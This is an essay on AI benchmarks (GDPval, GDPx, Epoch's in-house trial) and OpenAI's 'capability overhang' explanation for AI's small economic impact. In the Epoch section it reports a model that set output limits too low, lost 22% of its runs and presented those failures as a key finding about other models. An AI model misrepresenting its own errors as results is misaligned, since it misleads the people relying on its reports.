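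People make terrible mistakes too. OpenAI rated the severity of GPT-5's failures but not the experts', so the study cannot show which were more dangerous. But the experts' deliverables had been through several rounds of review, and ordinary office work often has not.

Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the errors they still make may be harder to catch. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 tasks, of which the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be noticed only by piecing together several sources. A reviewer can reject an unusable file in seconds, but has to redo much of the research to find a missing detail. Review time could therefore fall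 more slowly than the error rate, or rise.

### What the score has to do with GDP

GDPval is named for the way OpenAI chose its sectors. Brand and Burnham write that the test does not justify the name, since GDP has many more sources than GDPval captures. The score also weights every task equally, whatever the size of the occupation, and does not estimate how much more anyone would produce with AI.

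In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five models with freely available weights on the 220 public GDPval tasks and weighted the results by each sector's share of GDP and each occupation's share of employment. If a model's work beat or tied the expert's, they valued it at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, and otherwise at zero. The best of the five, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, saved 1.64 hours of expert time and produced $74.19 of value per task, at a running cost of about $1.92.

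Those 1.64 hours (about 98 minutes) don't account for the time a person needs to check the work. OpenAI's reviewers took 109 minutes on average, and at that pace, checking every draft would take longer than GLM 5.2 saves. The strongest closed models would do better, but the example shows that a dollar value based on wins and ties can be far from the actual gain in output. Even a real saving adds to GDP only if the expert does something useful with the time.

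The research firm SemiAnalysis has a different objection to GDPval's link with GDP. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing tasks by share of GDP was a mistake from the start, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few fields where the very best models earn back their high price. They think many ordinary tasks are already not worth the price of such a model. They also call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models, partly because OpenAI designed it before agents were in wide use. Their test, GDPx, leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and AI research.

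When GDPx came out in early November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Less than four weeks later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some scores are low because safety filters stop certain models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

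These scores do not refute the GDPval results. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, so that future models would have room to improve, and low scores on such tasks are weak evidence about the share of ordinary work that AI can do. Their argument about sampling is useful for ranking the best models or predicting where AI companies will earn money, but OpenAI's choice was better for explaining why the whole economy has changed so little. Government and real estate are large parts of the economy, and if AI is not worth its price there, that is one of the reasons.

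### Comparing models with each other, or with experts who use AI

GDPval is expensive to run because professionals have to grade the work, so many of the scores in circulation come from a cheaper variant, GDPval-AA, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs on the public tasks. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares two models' deliverables at a time, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 200 points above another should win about three comparisons in four.

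Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. GDPval-AA includes no human deliverables, so its top model could be far better or far worse than the experts and have the same rating. The ratings can still help estimate how a model would do on the original test. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, so Brand and Burnham inferred that it might have scored above 74% with OpenAI's human graders.

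Replacing human graders with a model also adds error. Zeinali and colleagues used a small Gemini model as their judge and compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 32 of GLM 5.2's deliverables. The judge and the experts agreed on 23, or 72%. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

For each task, the study compared GLM 5.2's work with two deliverables, one from an expert working without AI and one from an expert who used it. The experts with AI took about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did the work of experts without AI.

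The meaning of "expert level" depends on whether the expert can use AI. OpenAI's claim compares the model with a professional working without AI, and fewer professionals work that way every year. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant who uses AI needs a comparison with experts who use it, which is a harder test for the model. GLM 5.2 is weaker than the best closed models, so its result does not show how those models would compare with experts who use them. But as long as people add something to what a model produces, the standard a model must meet to replace them will rise as models improve.

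### Epoch's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tried the most direct method, giving models its own employees' work and judging the results as it would judge an employee's. The idea began with Anson Ho, a senior researcher there. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he tried to hand his own tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them.

In October 2026 Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65% of the items on Epoch's checklists (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every one of these deliverables or sent it back for revision.

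One error is an example of what the missing 35% can contain. Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report might have found it impressive. In the design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with too much information.

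Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

These results are compatible with a high score on GDPval. GDPval graders choose the better of two deliverables, but even the better one may need corrections before it meets an employer's requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the time. It could beat a hurried human expert most of the time and still produce work that needs fixing in about four cases out of ten. A human's first draft might need fixing too, but in an office a colleague would point out the problem and the human would revise it. Neither GDPval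 nor Epoch's trial gave the models a chance to revise their work after feedback.

Fortune (2026) reports similar results from an MIT study of a much wider range of jobs. In the study, AI mostly produced "minimally sufficient" work and was more likely to fail than succeed when a job required several steps, creativity or precision.

Hong and colleagues think their result may explain why AI's economic impact lags behind its benchmark scores. When work is 65% right, a person still has to find and fix the rest, so the large savings come only when a task passes the threshold and the person can leave it to the AI. By this reasoning, years of steady progress could have little visible effect, followed by rapid change if many tasks pass the threshold at about the same time. Epoch has seen one task, making basic charts, pass the threshold. It dropped that task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually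 got the charts right on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Removing the task was reasonable, but it makes AI's results look slightly worse than they were in Epoch's actual experience. The sample is also very small. A model that could do 10% of such tasks acceptably would still fail all 11 about 31% of the time, and one that could do 25% would fail them all about 4% of the time. The trial rules out these models doing most of Epoch's work unaided, but they may still be able to do a useful part of it.

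Results from one employer also can't represent the whole economy. Epoch's staff design experiments and explain data to the public, which takes more judgment than much office work, and the models did better on its clearly defined tasks than on its open-ended ones. At an insurer that processes thousands of similar claims, most tasks might be clearly defined. Epoch's managers also set the standard for the work, and another employer might accept a cluttered chart. It would help to know how often a new employee, with one attempt and no feedback, would meet every item on the same checklists.

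## OpenAI's explanation that adoption lags behind capability

By 2026 OpenAI's standard explanation for why such capable models had changed the economy so little was that people and firms used only a small part of what the models could do. In a November 2025 post, *AI progress and recommendations*, the company wrote that daily life "just kept going" after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test. In December it adopted the term "capability overhang" for the gap between capability and use.

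Other companies made much the same argument. Microsoft credits the phrase to its own Kevin Scott, who warned against assuming that firms will deploy models as fast as the models improve. The Decoder called the argument the AI industry's narrative for 2026, after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI's head of product, Fidji Simo, had both made it. Simo put much of the responsibility on OpenAI, writing in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that raw intelligence would not be enough and that the company had to turn it into useful products.

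### What OpenAI measured

On January 18, 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* defined the capability overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI also said there that it expected AI to enable "double-digit GDP growth", but gave no date. A longer report that month, *Ending the Capability Overhang*, defines the overhang without reference to the economy, as the gap between what the tools can do and how the typical user uses them. OpenAI then measured the gap between typical and heavy users.

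The main figure compares subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while it works out an answer. A "power user", at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user and almost three times as many per message, which suggests that power users send more than twice as many messages.

These numbers show that people use ChatGPT unequally, as they do most products, but not that the median user is losing anything. Someone who wants an email reworded needs few tokens and may get everything they wanted, while someone checking a proof needs many. Tokens also measure effort, so if a model reached the same answers with half the reasoning, its users would look less advanced.

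OpenAI calls the measure an "imperfect proxy" because it does not capture the upper limit of what the tools can do. It also argues that the true gap is larger, since its own employees average 15 times the typical Plus user's tokens. But employees of an AI company have unusual jobs, many of them in software or research. The country ranking is another reason for caution, because Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI says subscribers may be unusually keen where $20 is a larger share of income.

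The report's evidence on value comes from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Those who used more advanced features, such as data analysis, also reported saving more time. This is a correlation, and the workers estimated their own time savings. An analyst who works mostly with spreadsheets has more use for data analysis than a receptionist does, and will save more time with it, however well the receptionist knows the tool. A better test would be to train a random half of the workers in the advanced features and compare the output of the two halves.

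The most direct evidence of unused ability is that 19% of active users on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan have never tried data analysis and 14% have never tried reasoning. Those people may well be missing something. But at least four in five have tried each tool, so ignorance of the tools can't be the whole story for these users. (Trying something once is not the same as building it into a job, of course.)

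OpenAI cites GDPval as evidence that the models are capable enough, writing that they can complete about 70% of its tasks at expert level. The score is a share of comparisons on isolated tasks, as section three explains. If the score overstates what models can do in a real job, it overstates the overhang by the same amount.

### The argument in OpenAI's talks to business

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made this argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*, quotes her saying that frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence" of the average user. The figure is a token count, so "intelligence" is a generous term for it. Friar also reported that finance leaders were convinced AI was coming, and that deployment depended on returns, clean data and simpler systems. She called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap".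 Returns don't quite fit that description, because a finance chief waiting for better returns may be waiting for a better model.

In February, Altman told a Cisco conference that companies slow to adopt AI workers would be at a "huge disadvantage", according to TechRadar's *Companies that are not set up to quickly adopt AI workers*. He blamed slow adoption mainly on unresolved questions about governance, security and access to data. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible* reports his view that always-on agents need a new kind of security or data access that no one has invented yet. This is a real obstacle, but a different one from reluctance to use a finished tool. Cisco's summary of the event lists energy, infrastructure, security and slow enterprise adoption as the biggest limits on AI's impact, "not model capability".

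Altman was less certain in May, when he spoke to the head of Australia's Commonwealth Bank. In the bank's *'We try to think out loud'* (2026), he described economic adoption as "still very early" and said OpenAI had been roughly right about technology but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He had expected AI to do much more damage to entry-level office jobs, and was delighted to have been wrong. When asked why AI was not yet producing measurable gains in productivity and revenue, he said that companies needed a little longer, but that he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking in a year. This comes close to setting a deadline of May 2027 for his explanation.

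### Altman's admission in August 2026

Altman gave his fullest account in an August interview with the podcaster David Senra. Senra asked about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year when every business was up for grabs. Altman thought this was true of many software businesses but not of every business. When GPT-4 arrived in 2023, he had expected "much more disruption" very soon, especially among software companies. "I was wrong about a few things", he said, in remarks quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. He said the economy "just has so much inertia", and that people keep doing the same things, buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

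Altman said he was grateful for this lag because it would make the transition "smoother and slower", but it also meant that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he compared AI with smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the parts existed but nobody had found the right product. He called this "mostly a product failure".

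Senra asked Altman whether he resisted his own products. Altman said he had used computers the same way for 20 years. He now has Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, and thinks he should no longer be pasting text between messaging apps or scrolling through his inbox for the least painful message to open. He said he does it anyway because part of him thinks that this is what work is.

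In May he had explained the same behavior differently. He told Commonwealth Bank that he had tried using AI for his email and Slack messages, and could not imagine handing over his personal communication any time soon, because people care about dealing with people. If that is right, he prefers to do the job himself and is not failing to adopt a better tool. An outside observer would see an unused capability in either case, but there is value to recover only if he is failing to adopt a better tool.

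GPT-4 is also a poor example of inertia, because companies that declined to rebuild themselves around it in 2023 may have judged it correctly. OpenAI calculated that even GPT-4o, which came out a year later, would have slowed experts down on GDPval tasks.

The technology press was not very sympathetic. Windows Central wrote that Altman "effectively blamed those pesky humans" for not adopting ChatGPT, and set his remarks beside OpenAI's heavy losses and spending commitments. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) called his explanation debatable, and mentioned public distrust of AI executives and anger about data centers. The Next Web pointed out that he had not said how far off the timelines were, or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now considered wrong. His own forecast from January 2025 clearly failed. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalls in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce"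 in 2025?* that Altman had thought agents might "materially change the output of companies" that year.

Altman's general view has more support among economists. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said in July 2026 that AI would raise productivity even if the models never improved again, because people were using only a small part of what existing ones could do. Feng Difan reports the remark in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026). Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, made the milder point that transformations take time in *The AI Moment?* (February 2026).

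### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI has an obvious reason to say that customers should use AI more. It sells AI, has committed to enormous spending on computing power, and plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. The Verge's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'* noted that the company made adoption its priority for 2026 while spending heavily on infrastructure. *Ending the Capability Overhang* leads up to a list of programs OpenAI offers governments. The explanation also makes OpenAI's product look better, because it blames customers for the lag.

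OpenAI's commercial interest in the claim doesn't make it false. A company that sells insulation has the same kind of interest in telling people that their houses leak heat, and many houses do. But the interest is a reason to discount OpenAI's choice of measures and to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI, such as Furman, who agrees with much of the claim. Altman and Simo also blamed OpenAI's products, not only its users.

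### Adoption, productivity and revenue in late 2026

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of US businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share that did ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It was 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which follows the same survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated averages by firm size and found the highest use in the largest firms. He warns against comparing these figures with those from before November 2025, when the Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services.

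Ramp, which handles business spending, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's figure alongside one from the consulting firm McKinsey, which asked managers in 97 countries whether AI had helped operating profit. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) has the most recent numbers for individual workers.

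| Measure | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Late September to early October 2026 |
| The same, firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% | Six-survey average to early October 2026 |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Third quarter of 2026 |
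| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |
| McKinsey respondents who credit AI with any gain in operating profit | 37% | May to June 2026 |

These figures support OpenAI's claim that use is still limited and much of it is occasional. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

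AI's effect on GDP has two parts that people often treat as one. One is the demand from building data centers, which would exist even if nobody used them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this part with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, data-center investment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that the US imports about three quarters of it, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP (1.3 × 0.25). Adding the spending that came from the stock market boom raises the figure to 0.6%.

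The dispute is about the other part, productivity. Furman left it out of the calculation and described the signs of it as "debatable and not large". In July he had guessed that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. His best forecast was for annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, far below the double-digit growth that OpenAI expects AI to enable.

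US productivity has been growing faster, and some economists think AI is contributing. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) describes Erik Brynjolfsson's view that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity while firms invest in learning to use it, then raises it. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers another explanation, that output per worker rose as firms let go of surplus workers they had kept in 2020 and 2021. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that productivity growth had slowed again in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Brynjolfsson's view.

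Rapid revenue growth is evidence against the explanation that adoption lags behind capability. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd notes that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By his count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Long reports that Altman said that month that the industry's revenue had grown more steeply than anyone expected, and that OpenAI had taken on too many products in 2025 partly because it feared revenue would grow too slowly. Altman's comments to Senra about inertia came a month later.

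The two statements are compatible because the sums are still small relative to the economy. Furman puts the data-center buildout at $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of US GDP, which implies a GDP of roughly $34 trillion. Revenue of $100 billion, some of it from abroad, is about 0.3% of that, so it can double several times before most people notice.

### The comparison with electric motors

Economists who expect a delay often cite Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not see large productivity gains until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which brought only modest savings. Those large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order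 of the work, often in lighter single-story buildings.

Factory electrification is a good precedent for a long delay, but not a pure case of slow diffusion. Motors improved and electricity became much cheaper during those forty years, so a factory owner who waited was partly waiting for a better product. Motors also couldn't help redesign the factories that used them, as AI might.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that AI labor should spread through firms much more easily than human workers do. Companies hire people all the time, even though it is risky because it is hard to tell who is good. With AI, a firm can run as many copies as it likes of a model it has already checked. If models were at the level of AGI, he writes, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on them. He attributes the low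 revenue to models being "nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers".

Patel put AI revenue four orders of magnitude below what knowledge workers earn. That estimate was too pessimistic even then, since OpenAI's revenue alone reached an annual rate of more than $20 billion in 2025, about a thousandth of the $20 trillion that knowledge workers earn. His argument is strong against the claim that AGI has already arrived, but weaker against the claim of a more modest capability overhang. A company can't simply hire a model that can do a tenth of a job, because someone first has to separate out the tasks the model can do, which takes time.

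### What each explanation predicts

If slow adoption is the main problem, firms that reorganize around today's models should gain a lot now, and the gains should keep spreading for years even if AI companies release nothing new. If the models instead lack abilities that real jobs need, those firms should stall until better models come out.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms use AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. More than two thirds use AI themselves, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. OpenAI could fairly say that nobody should expect much from so little use. But low use may also be a sensible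 response to a tool that doesn't help much, and the survey can't show which came first. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years, which suggests they don't expect large gains from capabilities they have yet to use.

Time saved with AI also does not always lead to more output. Fortune (2026) describes a study of 200 employees at a technology company, who finished tasks faster with AI but filled the time with other work, took fewer breaks and often worked longer. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The gains came mostly from new products and higher demand rather than from lower costs.

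Furman's description of firms is the best support for slow diffusion. He told Feng that most have not really used AI at scale, that some have become less productive because they pay people to experiment with it, and that perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and benefited markedly. If the others could copy that 10%, the overhang would be large. But the 10% is his rough estimate, and these firms may have succeeded because their work suits today's models. A software company's success is weak evidence of what a hotel could do with the same model.

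The rapid adoption of AI coding tools is some evidence that missing abilities slow adoption elsewhere. Altman told Commonwealth Bank that it was among the fastest enterprise adoptions he had seen. Large companies moved quickly once a tool worked well enough, even though their security rules and habits hadn't changed. On a smaller scale, Epoch AI partly automated its basic charts once a model could make them. Programmers are easier to convert than most workers because they like new tools and can test the results, so this doesn't settle why adoption is slow in other jobs.

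In October 2026 Altman gave both explanations for a single case. Researchers using AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and Cheeky Pint's host asked him why finding them had taken so long. He answered that the models had kept getting better at finding such flaws, and that people "just hadn't really used them" to look at everything. Researchers could measure the overhang directly in this case by giving last year's models the same code and instructions and counting how many of the flaws they find.
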